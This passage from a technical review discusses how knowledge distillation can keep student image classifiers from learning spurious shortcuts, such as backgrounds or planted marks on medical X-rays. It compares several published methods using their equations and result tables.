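Two models can give the same answers on the training images for different reasons. Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, therefore define transferred knowledge by what happens when an image changes. They treat an image as the product of underlying factors $z$, such as the bird and the background, which a process $g$ turns into pixels. A model $f$ uses a set of factors $I$ on that image if

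$$f(g(z'))=f(g(z))\quad\text{whenever } z'_I=z_I$$

Changing anything outside $I$ does not affect the model's output. For example, if $I$ contains only the bird, replacing the lake with a meadow makes no difference. The set of all factors passes this test trivially, so the informative set is the smallest one that passes. A student has acquired its teacher's knowledge if the same changes leave both models' outputs unchanged.

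Wu and colleagues compared plain output matching with two methods that might transfer more of this. The first, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the usual distillation loss:

$$\big\lVert J_S(x)-J_T(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a table of derivatives that shows how much each output probability changes when each pixel changes slightly. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, changing the water pixels hardly affects a robust teacher's output but does affect the output of a student that relies on the background. The penalty can detect this difference on an aligned photograph, which output matching often can't. But derivatives describe only small changes, and they shrink as a model becomes confident. With two classes, they are proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.02 at 98%. The penalty is therefore weak on the easy aligned photographs that make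 up most of the data.

The second method, contrastive matching, trains the student to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\big[\log h(z_T,z_S)\big]+N\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{different}}\big[\log(1-h(z_T,z_S))\big]$$

In this formula, $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the teacher's and student's features. The function $h$, which is trained alongside the student, estimates the probability that the two came from the same image, and $N$ is the number of mismatched pairs for each matched one. A student that encodes only the background produces similar features for images of two different ducks on similar lakes, so $h$ can't correctly pair those features with the teacher's.

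The main test used a version of Dominoes with three clues to the label: a photograph, a picture of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. Wu and colleagues varied which clues were present in the teacher's data, the student's data and the test data, which gave 343 combinations for each method. The teacher and the student had the same architecture.

With plain output matching, students learned the box when it was in both training sets and neglected the photograph and the clothing. Jacobian matching had a subtle effect, making students less likely to pick up a clue present only in their own data, as when a robust teacher is paired with a biased distillation set. Wu and colleagues conclude that it is useful when the teacher's data is cleaner than the student's. They also report that the divergence between teacher and student outputs rose when the two had learned from different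 clues, so the match was not closer in every sense.

Contrastive matching gave the lowest divergence between teacher and student and strongly suppressed the box when it was missing from one of the two training sets. It also reduced accuracy by about 40%. Wu and colleagues suspect that longer training would remove this drop but didn't test it.

Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment on strings of bits. The label depended on whether certain bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and a few extra bits could provide an easier clue to the same answer. The teacher used only the hard rule. Students learned it too, though more slowly as the easy clue became more common, and Jacobian matching sped them up. When every training example contained the easy clue, students never learned the hard rule. Wu and colleagues warn that their results vary with the dataset and type of data and may not generalize.

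### Matching only the relevant features

Chormai and colleagues found one method that handled a perfect correlation better than this. In their experiment with wading birds and pasted digits, they tested four methods that match internal layers as well as outputs. There is reason to expect these to help, because matching the outputs alone doesn't require the student to use the bird. It can infer the class from a "3" in the corner, and so predict the teacher's output almost perfectly. But it needs information from the bird itself to match how the teacher's features differ between two flamingos in different poses.

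The most successful method, SubDistill, first asks which part of the teacher's features matters for the task. At each of four layers it takes the teacher's activations $a_T$ and measures how sensitive the five bird scores are to each one. It then finds a small set of directions $U$ that accounts for as much of the relevant activity as possible, and trains the student to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert V(a_S-\mu_S)-U^\top(a_T-\mu_T)\big\rVert^2$$

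where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are average activations. The trainable matrix $V$ lines the student's activations up with the teacher's, but a constraint prevents it from stretching some directions and shrinking others. Since the teachers had no reason to use the digits, the chosen directions should contain little about them.

The other three methods match maps of where each layer is most active (attention transfer), maximise the information that teacher and student layers share (VID), or align the layers through a constrained adapter (VKD). With a matching digit on every training image, the students' accuracy was as follows:

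| Method | ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | WideResNet101 to a mobile network | Vision transformer to a compact one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 45.6% | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| Attention transfer | 52.0% | 29.3% | 24.3% |
| VID | 61.6% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| VKD | 57.2% | 30.7% | 28.5% |
| SubDistill | 86.4% | 66.9% | 58.3% |

Chormai and colleagues say SubDistill's performance remains high, which is fair for the first pair of networks. On the other two pairs, it scored 30 and 38 points lower than when trained on images without digits. When only half the training images had digits, it stayed above 91% on all three pairs.

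The other layer-matching methods did little better than guessing on the two harder pairs, so matching internal features isn't enough by itself. Chormai and colleagues attribute SubDistill's success to closer alignment with the teacher. VKD also restricts how its adapter can transform features, so SubDistill's choice of relevant directions is a likelier explanation than that restriction. But comparing whole methods can't isolate the effect of that choice.

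The results also call for caution because all three authors helped develop SubDistill and the study covers only images with an artificial shortcut. Someone who chose the settings without knowing about that shortcut would probably get worse results. Chormai and colleagues also didn't include DeTT or any other method designed to counter shortcuts.

### Changing the weights during training

DeTT fixes its extra weights before distillation begins. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, instead update them as the student learns. Their method, DEDIER, attaches a small classifier to one of the student's early layers. After every pass through the data, they train this classifier to predict the label and look at its answers, called early readouts. Simple features such as water tend to be available in early layers, so a confident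 wrong readout suggests that the shortcut points the wrong way. The distillation loss for each example then gets the weight

$$w=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the readout is right}\\ \exp(\beta\,m^{\alpha}) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the readout's margin, the difference between its two highest probabilities, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings.

When Tiwari and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds for a single pass, early readouts misclassified nearly all the conflicting images, but also many others. Only about 10 to 20% of the errors belonged to the worst groups. The margin is meant to correct for this, because readouts are more confident in their errors on conflicting images. With the settings chosen for Waterbirds ($\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=4$), however, a margin of 0.9 gives a weight of 53 and a margin of 0.1 still gives 35, which is close to an on-off rule and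 to DeTT's weight of 50. Settings that graded the weights more steeply gave similar accuracy, while readouts from later layers gave lower worst-group accuracy. The margin therefore probably matters less than the use of early layers and the regular updates.

The highest weights go to the right images, those that conflict with the spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, the two conflicting groups received average weights of 49 and 39, and the two aligned groups received 3 and 11. By those figures, conflicting images make up 5% of the training data but about 31% of the total weight.

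DEDIER's worst-group accuracy was 89.8% on Waterbirds, 89.6% on CelebA, 78.3% on CivilComments and 78.9% on MultiNLI. It scored two or three points higher than DeTT on Waterbirds and CivilComments and tied with it on CelebA. The size of its advantage on MultiNLI is unclear because Tiwari and colleagues report 77.9% for DeTT, while Lee and Lee, who developed DeTT, report 70.2%. The two papers also used slightly different teachers. DEDIER has the practical advantage of needing neither a projector nor a separately trained biased model, though it needs true labels to train the readouts.

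### Choosing between teachers

With several teachers, the weights can go to teachers as well as examples. The usual approach is to average the teachers' outputs, which lets a biased majority outvote a robust minority. Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, use a deliberately uncorrected model as a guide to which teachers to avoid. For each example $i$, they compute the direction in which each teacher would move the student's parameters $\theta$, and the direction in which the biased model would move them. Teacher $t$ then gets the weight

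$$W_t(x_i)=1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_i^{t},\ \nabla_\theta \ell_i^{b}\big)$$

where $\ell_i^{t}$ and $\ell_i^{b}$ are the student's distillation losses against that teacher and against the biased model. (One sentence in the paper describes the weighting the other way round, but its formula and algorithm both agree with this version.)

With two classes, a single photograph can only raise or lower the student's probability of "waterbird", so the cosine is either 1 or −1 and the weight is either 0 or 2. Suppose the student gives a duck in a meadow a probability of 0.5. The biased model's 0.1 would lower it. A robust teacher's 0.9 would raise it and gets a weight of 2, while a biased teacher's 0.2 would lower it and gets 0. If every teacher moves the probability in the same direction as the biased model, all the weights are zero and the method cannot choose between them.

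Kenfack and colleagues made ten teachers robust by retraining their last layers, then distilled them into a smaller student without using any labels.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teachers (average of individual scores) | 90.9% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| Small model with its own last layer retrained | 86.7% | 88.9% | 76.5% |
| Student of averaged teachers | 82.9% | 83.4% | 75.0% |
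| Student with adaptive weights | 87.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% |

Adaptive weights beat simple averaging on all three datasets, although the difference on CivilComments is well within the variation between runs. Retraining the small model's own last layer (second row) is a stronger baseline, because it uses the same kind of group-balanced data that made the teachers robust and needs no teachers. The adaptive student beat this baseline by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 3 points on CelebA but did slightly worse on CivilComments, which is a modest improvement for a method that used ten large networks as teachers.

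The method makes more sense when someone has a mixed set of teachers and doesn't know which to trust. In a test with five teachers, only one of them robust, it achieved much higher worst-group accuracy than the other distillation methods.

### When the teacher keeps some bias

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same worst-group accuracy. Closer matching can therefore help even when the teacher is biased, as long as the student would otherwise do worse, which is often the case. Kenfack and colleagues' uncorrected teachers averaged 65.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Smaller students trained on the teachers' averaged outputs scored 46.4%, and students the same size as the teachers scored 63.7%. But adaptive weights raised the smaller students only to 55.0%, about the same as the 54.1% that a small model reached with ordinary training and no teacher.

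The relevant comparison is with what a small model could achieve if the effort went into making it robust directly. Lee and Lee provide one by replacing their GroupDRO teachers with weaker ones trained by Just Train Twice:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Just Train Twice | 86.0% | 77.2% |
| Student, soft labels only | 73.6% | 76.7% |
| Student, SimKD | 65.2% | 73.9% |
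| Student, DeTT | 77.0% | 78.9% |
| Small model, Just Train Twice, no teacher | 80.5% | 77.8% |

DeTT was still the best way to distil these teachers. On Waterbirds, though, the student lost so much in the transfer that the small model did better when trained without a teacher. Lee and Lee blame overfitting. The teacher classified every training image correctly, and so did the student, even though it had never trained on the true labels. The student had apparently copied features that worked on the training images but were less useful on new ones.

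A student that matches its teacher more closely can also copy the pattern of the teacher's mistakes. Lee and Lee found that a DeTT student's worst group tended to be its teacher's worst group, even when another group had fewer examples after weighting. Wu and colleagues found that contrastive matching suppressed clues that only the teacher or only the student had seen, but could pass on a simple clue that was in both the teacher's and the student's data. SubDistill would presumably have the same problem, since a teacher that relied on the digits would have digit information among its most relevant features.

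*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* offers similar evidence, though it doesn't focus on shortcuts. Compared with control models that had no useful teacher, students often gained more agreement with their teachers' wrong answers than with their right ones. This difference grew with the weight given to the teacher's outputs.

That imbalance may be partly arithmetic. If a control model already agrees with 95% of the teacher's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, agreement can rise by at most 5 points on the correct answers and 60 on the wrong ones. The extra agreement on wrong answers is still a concern with a biased teacher, because its mistakes fall mostly in the conflicting groups that determine worst-group accuracy. Giving the true labels some weight is an obvious safeguard because they correct the teacher's mistakes, but with Lee and Lee's robust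 teachers, an even mix of true and soft labels gave lower worst-group accuracy than soft labels alone on all four datasets.

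## What can a teacher with cleaner data or extra information do?

Most of the robust teachers so far needed group labels or came pretrained on ordinary photographs. A hospital may have neither, but it may have a few hundred X-rays that it knows are free of the shortcut, which can be enough to train a teacher. A student of that teacher can perform nearly as well as a model trained entirely on clean data, even when the shortcut perfectly predicts the label in the student's training images. But the student has to match more than the teacher's final answers, and nearly all the evidence comes from shortcuts that researchers added to the images.

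### A specialist teacher for medical images

The most thorough test is by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. Their main task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, using 2,914 training images from the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays. X-rays of this condition often show a chest drain because treatment has already begun. A model that learns to rely on drains will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

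Boland and colleagues used artificial shortcuts so that they could control them. They added either faint noise to the whole image or a small square, whose position was fixed in some tests and varied in others. In the hardest setting, the shortcut matched the diagnosis on all of the student's training images. They repeated the tests on ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones using 1,120 training images.

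The method works as follows:

1. Set aside 20% of the training images, free of the shortcut, and train the teacher on them. The student never trains on these images.
2. Freeze the teacher and attach a linear probe to each of its intermediate layers. A probe is a very simple classifier, which averages the layer's features over the image and predicts the label from those averages.
3. Train the student on the other 80%, which contain the shortcut. It has to predict the correct label and also match the teacher's probes with probes of its own.
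4. After each pass through the data, hold the student fixed and retrain its probes, so that they keep up with its changing features.

The student's loss adds the mismatch between the probes to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L = H(y, s) + \sum_{\ell} D\big(s_\ell\,\|\,t_\ell\big)$$

Here $s$ is the student's final prediction, and $s_\ell$ and $t_\ell$ are the probabilities from the student's and teacher's probes at layer $\ell$. The sum also includes the final outputs, and every term has the same weight.

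On aligned images, where output matching is weakest, a robust teacher and a biased student may agree at the end of the network but not in the middle. Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and also contains the noise. A probe on one of the teacher's early layers might give the disease a probability of 55%, because those layers have only found edges and textures. The student's probe at the same depth might already give 99%, because the noise is easy to detect. The divergence is then

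$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.55}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.45}\approx 0.54\ \text{nats}$$

This mismatch occurs on an aligned image, so the student can learn from it without any conflicting examples. DEDIER's early readouts are also probes, but DEDIER uses them to find and upweight conflicting images, which can't work when there are none.

### Why noise shows up earlier than a square

Boland and colleagues checked whether shortcuts leave this trace. They measured a layer's confidence by how far its probe's predictions were from 50%, and compared a network trained on clean X-rays with networks trained on X-rays altered with noise or squares. The network trained with noise was far more confident than the clean one from the earliest layers. In the network trained with squares, most of the extra confidence appeared only in later layers.

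They attribute this to how much processing each shortcut needs. A unit in an early layer responds to only a tiny patch of the image, but the noise is in every patch, so these units can detect it, and the probe's averaging combines the evidence from the whole image. The noise values also range from 0 to 0.15, so adding them probably makes the image brighter overall, which is an even simpler clue. A square is harder to detect because its edges look much like the other edges in an X-ray, and the network has to combine several edges to recognise the shape.

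Overconfidence doesn't reliably indicate that a network has learned a shortcut. It was much weaker in DenseNet-121, a larger network, when the validation images contained the shortcut equally often in both classes. Boland and colleagues suspect that their stopping rule was responsible, because it ends training once the validation loss stops improving, which may be before a large network depends fully on the shortcut. When the validation images contained the same correlation as the training images, the overconfidence was much stronger.

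### How much the clean teacher helps

The main measure is a gap in true positive rate, meaning the share of diseased patients that a model detects. Boland and colleagues compared this share between diseased images in which the shortcut points to disease and those in which it points to health. The test images contained the shortcut equally often in both classes. These are the gaps after training with a perfect correlation:

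| Gap in true positive rate | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | X-rays, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, moving square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.777 | 0.844 |
| CutMix | 0.993 | 0.503 | 0.126 | 1.000 | 0.359 | 0.116 |
| Student of a clean teacher | 0.377 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.034 | 0.074 |
| Trained on clean data | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

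CutMix replaces patches of each training image with patches from other images. It had the smallest gap of the four simpler methods that Boland and colleagues tried at this setting in three of the four tests with squares. On skin images with the fixed square, random rotation and flipping had a smaller gap, 0.161.

A gap of 1.000 is the worst possible. With the fixed square, the ordinary model found every collapsed lung when the square indicated disease and none when it didn't. The clean teacher's student found 86.2% and 78.3% in the same two cases.

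A model that is equally bad on both kinds of image would also have a small gap, so accuracy matters too. Boland and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, where guessing gives 0.5. With the fixed square, the AUC was 0.533 after ordinary training, 0.747 with the teacher and 0.755 for the model trained on clean data, so the student had learned to detect the disease as well as to ignore the square. The results were similar on X-rays from a different institution with no added shortcut, where the three models scored 0.548, 0.759 and 0.737.

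Noise in the X-rays was the hardest case, with a gap of 0.377. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise destroys fine texture that helps with the diagnosis. The gap fell only to 0.364 when the shortcut's link to the label weakened from 100% to 75%, which supports this explanation, because the gap should have fallen more if the student were mainly learning the correlation. But the clean model had a gap of only 0.131 on the same noisy test images, so damage to the test images can't be the whole explanation.

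A student can outperform a teacher trained on clean data, as happened with noisy skin images. The teacher found 85.8% of malignant lesions without noise and 44.9% with it, presumably because its training data had no noise. The student was trained on noisy images and did much better on them.

When the fixed square matched the diagnosis on 95% of X-rays, the student had a gap of 0.089, against 0.978 for GroupDRO and 0.946 for Just Train Twice. But Boland and colleagues didn't tune those two methods to the medical data, and apparently neither had access to the clean images. With a weaker correlation of 75%, the simpler methods sometimes had slightly smaller gaps than the student. CutMix had a gap of 0.055 against the student's 0.061 on X-rays with the moving square, and GroupDRO had 0.057 against 0.063 on skin images with the moving square. A clean teacher is most useful when conflicting examples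 are very rare or missing.

### What the intermediate layers contribute

Most of the improvement comes from matching the intermediate layers. On X-rays with the fixed square, matching only the final outputs gave an AUC of 0.640 and a gap of 0.662. Matching five intermediate layers as well gave an AUC of 0.747 and a gap of 0.079, and matching all 17 did no better (0.742 and 0.083).

The choice of which layers to match seems to matter little. In the five-layer version, the program picked five layers at random from the teacher and, separately, five from the student on every pass through the data, then paired them in order of depth. The student's sixth layer might have to match the teacher's third layer on one pass and ninth on the next. If the method depended on copying particular features at particular depths, this should have made it fail, but it still worked.

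A further experiment by Boland and colleagues suggests what the layers do pass on. They first replaced the specialist teacher with a network trained only on ImageNet, not on medical data. Then they removed the teacher and trained the student to keep its intermediate predictions close to 50% for every image.

| X-rays | Gap, fixed square | AUC, fixed square | Gap, noise | AUC, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
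| Ordinary training | 1.000 | 0.533 | 1.000 | 0.489 |
| No teacher, low confidence | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.351 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet teacher | 0.239 | 0.660 | 0.285 | 0.633 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.079 | 0.747 | 0.377 | 0.689 |

Boland and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs knowledge of the task. This holds for AUC, which was clearly highest with the specialist. But the gap fell from 1.000 to 0.109 with no teacher, and with noise both alternatives had a slightly smaller gap than the specialist. Most of the reduction in bias therefore seems to come from keeping the student from becoming confident too early. The clean teacher mainly adds accuracy, probably because its probes allow confidence where the evidence of disease justifies it, which a blanket penalty doesn't.

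### How clean and how large must the teacher's data be?

In these experiments the teacher's images were perfectly clean, because nobody had added the shortcut to them. Someone working with real X-rays would have to pick out clean ones by hand, and would want to know how many they need and how much harm it does to include an image with the shortcut by mistake.

A teacher can help even with little clean data. Boland and colleagues reduced the teacher's share of the skin images from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, or 56 photographs. Students of the 5% teacher were still much less biased than ordinary models, although both bias and accuracy improved steadily with more clean data. Clean images from another institution also helped, but a teacher trained on about 400 of these X-rays was less useful than one trained on 10% of the CheXpert images, a smaller set.

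The teacher can be smaller than the student, the reverse of usual distillation. This is useful because a large network would overfit so few images, and the method relies more on the teacher's predictions being cautious than on their being accurate. With AlexNet, a small and old architecture, as the teacher, the larger ResNet-18 reached an AUC of 0.74 with the fixed square. With ResNet-18 as the teacher, DenseNet-121 reached 0.69. Ordinary training gave the two students 0.53 and 0.52, respectively.

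Leftover shortcuts are a more serious problem. Boland and colleagues put the shortcut into 5%, 10% or 15% of the teacher's diseased images and none of its healthy ones. The moving square did not noticeably harm the student even at 15%, but the noise and the fixed square did at 5%, which is only about 15 images, judging by the size of the dataset. Networks readily use a very easily detected feature even when it is rare. It therefore makes sense to remove the most obvious marks first, such as hospital logos and treatment devices, which are also the ones a person is most likely to notice.

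The method also worked when Boland and colleagues added two shortcuts at once, one for each diagnosis. The students outperformed GroupDRO and Just Train Twice at every correlation strength, and in most cases their performance was close to the clean model's.

In the X-ray and skin-image experiments, the validation set used to decide when to stop training contained the shortcut equally often in both classes. Building such a set requires knowing about the shortcut. Ordinary training used the same validation set and still failed, so the set doesn't explain the difference between the methods, but it may have raised all the scores. Boland and colleagues tested the method without a balanced validation set on simulated 3D brain scans, where a subtle change in the brain's shape went with the disease label 65% of the time in the training, validation and test data. The teacher reduced the gap significantly,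 but not to the level of a model trained on clean scans.

It is hard to say how far the students surpassed their teachers, because Boland and colleagues show the teachers' scores only in a graph, without the numbers. The comparison is important because if a teacher trained on 20% of the data is almost as good as its student, the other 80% has contributed little.

### Marking the regions to ignore

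Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023) report their teachers' scores in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, and their students often scored far better. This is because the teacher only marks the parts of each image that the student should ignore, and the student learns the diagnosis from the true labels.

They train a teacher on a small clean set, either 10% or 1% of the training data. For each of the remaining images, which contain the shortcut, they compute a saliency map from the teacher, in this case how strongly its output responds to a small change in each pixel. They scale the map to run from 0 to 1 and mark every pixel that falls below a threshold, usually 0.01. A teacher that has never learned to use a hospital tag should respond weakly to the pixels of the tag, so the tag should fall inside the marked area. The student then trains on the whole image with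 this loss:

$$L = H(y,q) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\big\lVert M_\ell\odot A_\ell\big\rVert_1$$

The activation map $A_\ell$ is the summed activity of all the units at each position in layer $\ell$. $M_\ell$ is the marked area, widened by a pixel on each side and reduced to the layer's size. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two position by position, so only activity inside the marked area counts, and the double bars denote the sum of the results. $N$ is the number of layers with a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

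The method relies on the fact that convolutional layers roughly preserve position. A tag in the top left corner of an X-ray produces activity in the top left corner of the activation map, so a penalty on that corner suppresses that activity.

Earlier methods instead penalised the output's sensitivity to the marked pixels, which requires derivatives of derivatives and is slow to compute. On a ResNet-18, the best-known of these methods processed 12.5 batches of images per second, compared with 36.7 with activation penalties and 38.5 with no penalty. Zhang and colleagues also found that a tag could reappear in deeper layers even after a sensitivity penalty had apparently removed it.

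They tested the method on detecting pneumonia in 5,232 chest X-rays of children and on grading arthritis on a five-point scale in 8,260 knee X-rays. The healthy chest images had "ABC" printed in a corner and the others had "XYZ", while the knee images had a different string of letters for each grade. In the harder version of each test set, they swapped or shuffled these tags. The pneumonia results are F-scores, which combine the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were correct, so higher is better. The knee results are average errors, measured in grades, so lower is better.

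| Source of the marked areas | Pneumonia, DenseNet-121 | Pneumonia, ResNet-18 | Pneumonia, VGG-16 | Knees, DenseNet-121 | Knees, ResNet-18 | Knees, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 0.426 | 0.711 | 0.717 | 1.650 | 1.641 | 1.587 |
| Random | 0.302 | 0.666 | 0.875 | 1.590 | 1.148 | 1.212 |
| Teacher with 1% clean data | 0.935 | 0.898 | 0.904 | 0.776 | 1.153 | 0.890 |
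| Teacher with 10% clean data | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.758 | 1.009 | 0.889 |
| Exact position of the tags | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.587 |
| None, trained on clean data | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.490 |

On pneumonia, replacing exact annotations with a teacher's guesses lowered students' scores by only one to three points. The teacher with 1% of the data had trained on about 50 images and had an F-score of just 0.668, yet its students reached about 0.9. Training a student to copy the same teacher's answers was much less effective. When Zhang and colleagues tried this approach, known as plain distillation, the DenseNet-121 student scored 0.695. A network that classifies pneumonia poorly can still respond so weakly to the corners of an X-ray that the method marks them as areas to ignore.

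They also tried two of the matching methods from the previous section with these teachers. On pneumonia, attention transfer did about as well as activation penalties with two of the three networks and a little worse with DenseNet-121. Jacobian matching left the students heavily dependent on the tags. This fits poorly with Wu and colleagues' suggestion that Jacobian matching helps when the teacher's data is cleaner than the student's, although their teachers had much more data.

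### The cost of poor annotations

Noisy annotations did much more harm on the knee data. With DenseNet-121, the average error rose from 0.623 grades with exact annotations to 0.758 with the better teacher's annotations. With ResNet-18, it rose from 0.607 to 1.009, and the weaker teacher's annotations were no better than random ones.

The teachers were weak at this task. The one with 1% of the data had an average error of 1.226 grades. Some of the failed students had an error of 1.245 in all five runs, which looks like the error from assigning every knee the same grade. A teacher barely better than that has learned little about which parts of a knee matter, so it gives a student little information about what to ignore.

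Raising the threshold marks more of the tag but also more of the joint, and it didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1, the error of the VGG-16 student trained by the better teacher rose from 0.889 to 1.154, and the student relied more on the tags. This is probably because the penalty also made the useful parts of the image harder to use, which left the tag as the easiest way to reduce the loss.

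A test on handwritten digits is one reason to check such results against random annotations. The shortcut was a small patch in one corner whose brightness matched the digit. With the patches shuffled, ordinary training scored 81.9%, the better teacher's annotations raised this to 96.6%, and random annotations raised it to 96.1%. Almost all of the gain on this task came from penalising activity in general, much as Boland and colleagues' low-confidence penalty produced most of its benefit without a teacher.

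Activation penalties work only under certain conditions. The shortcut must not overlap the features that matter, so the penalties can't remove noise that covers the lungs or a mark on top of the diseased area. The teacher must not respond to the shortcut, and it must be good enough at the task to respond to those features. Zhang and colleagues also had to know what the shortcut was and be able to change it, because they chose the penalty's strength using validation images with shuffled tags. The saliency map must also be roughly right, and *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports that recent research has found such maps unreliable and therefore a poor signal to optimise. This is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues than for some others, because they use the teacher's map once to draw the marked area and don't train the student to produce a particular map.

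### Matching the teacher's explanations

In *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024) train the student to match the teacher's heatmap, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the score for a class. This method, called explanation distillation, can be used even when the shortcut lies on the object itself. In one of their datasets, each handwritten digit has its own colour, with every 3 in red, so no marked area could separate the colour from the digit.

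Their preferred heatmap comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts with the network's score for one class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j=\sum_i \frac{a_j w_{ji}}{z_i+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i)}\,R_i$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of input $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $j$ to unit $i$, and $z_i$ is the total that unit $i$ receives. $R_i$ is the relevance that has already reached unit $i$. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and receives 3 from an input that detects a bill and 1 from an input that detects water, the bill input gets a relevance of 3 and the water input gets 1, ignoring $\varepsilon$.

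The student's loss is the difference between its heatmap $g_S$ and the teacher's $g_T$, adjusted for their overall size:

$$d(g_T,g_S)=\frac{\lVert g_T-g_S\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\lVert g_T\rVert_1\,\lVert g_S\rVert_1}}$$

In a photograph of a duck on a lake, all of the teacher's relevance might fall on the duck and all of the student's on the water, with each map totaling 1. The maps then don't overlap, so the numerator and the loss are both 2, although both networks give the right answer with the same confidence. As with the probes, the mismatch appears on an aligned photograph. Bassi and colleagues average this loss over several blurred versions of the maps, which are easier to match. They explain the teacher's top class half of the time and one of the other classes otherwise, so the student also has to use the same evidence as the teacher to reject a class.

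Bassi and colleagues left the correct labels out of the loss because a term for them would reward the student for using the shortcut. They would then have had to balance that term against the one that discourages the shortcut, and finding the right balance requires validation images in which the shortcut fails.

They tested the method on three datasets in which the shortcut matched the label on every training and validation image. The second contains two breeds of dog, each wearing its own kind of tie, and the third contains objects pasted onto scenes that match their class. These are the accuracies on test images where the shortcut points to a wrong class:

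| Method | Coloured digits | Dogs with ties | Objects on scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.2% | 62.4% | 9.8% |
| Matching outputs | 87.3% | 75.2% | 52.4% |
| Matching features | 85.1% | 53.5% | 65.2% |
| Attention transfer | not tested | 78.2% | 57.4% |
| Matching input gradients | 87.7% | 72.3% | 16.4% |
| Matching LRP heatmaps | 98.3% | 77.2% | 69.2% |
| Teacher | 98.7% | 96.0% | 71.4% |

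On the digits and the scenes, students trained to match LRP heatmaps came within about two points of their teachers. The other kinds of heatmap were less dependable. Input gradients become noisier in larger networks, and training students to match them didn't converge well on the scenes, which had the largest student.

Output matching did better than the experiments of Chormai and colleagues would suggest, where students trained under a perfect correlation scored between 24% and 46%. A teacher's outputs can therefore sometimes teach a student a good deal even without conflicting images. But the result depended heavily on the learning rate. When Bassi and colleagues reduced it from 0.01 to 0.001 on the coloured digits, the loss of accuracy between matching and misleading colours grew from 12.7 to 37.5 points for output matching, but stayed at about one point for LRP. Someone whose validation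 images all contain the shortcut cannot tell which learning rate is better.

The result on dogs is weaker. The teacher was CLIP, a large model trained on a wide variety of captioned images, which could recognise the breeds without training on these photographs. LRP scored two points above output matching and one below attention transfer. The reported scores are all consistent with a test set of about 100 photographs, in which case these differences amount to one or two photographs. All the students scored far below CLIP's 96%. Learning from CLIP was so difficult that Bassi and colleagues helped the heatmap methods by training the student's last layer to match CLIP's outputs, while the heatmaps trained all the other layers. The two losses don't compete because they train different layers.

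Boland and colleagues object that such a general-purpose teacher lacks knowledge of the student's task. This objection applies to the teacher Bassi and colleagues used for the dog task, but they trained their other two teachers on the students' tasks.

A heatmap loss also depends on the heatmap accurately showing what the network uses. Some heatmaps are computed only from the last layers, so they are accurate only if each position there still corresponds to the same position in the image. Bassi and colleagues point to evidence that networks trained on such maps easily learn to break this correspondence, so that the map looks right while the network still uses the shortcut. Their own results fit this, since students that matched Grad-CAM, a popular map of this type, scored 23.8% on the scenes. LRP avoids this problem by tracing the score back to the pixels, but all three datasets are artificial,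 and it is unknown whether LRP works as well on shortcuts that nobody planted.

### Teachers with inputs that the student lacks

The teacher for the objects on scenes wasn't robust. Bassi and colleagues had replaced the background of every image it received with random noise, and its accuracy fell from about 70% to about 15% on ordinary images. It was a good teacher only because its inputs were cleaner. During distillation, the teacher received each image with the scene removed, while the student received the original photograph and had to match the teacher's heatmap. Since the teacher's relevance had to come from the object, the student learned to rely on the object as well. The student became almost as accurate as the teacher without needing the background removed.

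This arrangement does not assume a robust teacher, but it makes two other assumptions. The first is that someone can remove the shortcut from the training images, for example by using outlines of the objects. The second is that the two versions of each image line up, so that their heatmaps can be compared point by point. Removing the background keeps them aligned, but cropping or rotating the object would not.

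TIPMI, a method from 2024, gives its teacher a different kind of extra input, called mediating information. A mediator is something that lies between the input and the label. In the bird task it could be an expert's notes on each bird's bill and feet, which are visible in the photograph and determine whether the label is "waterbird". If the label depends on the photograph $x$ only through the notes $m$, then

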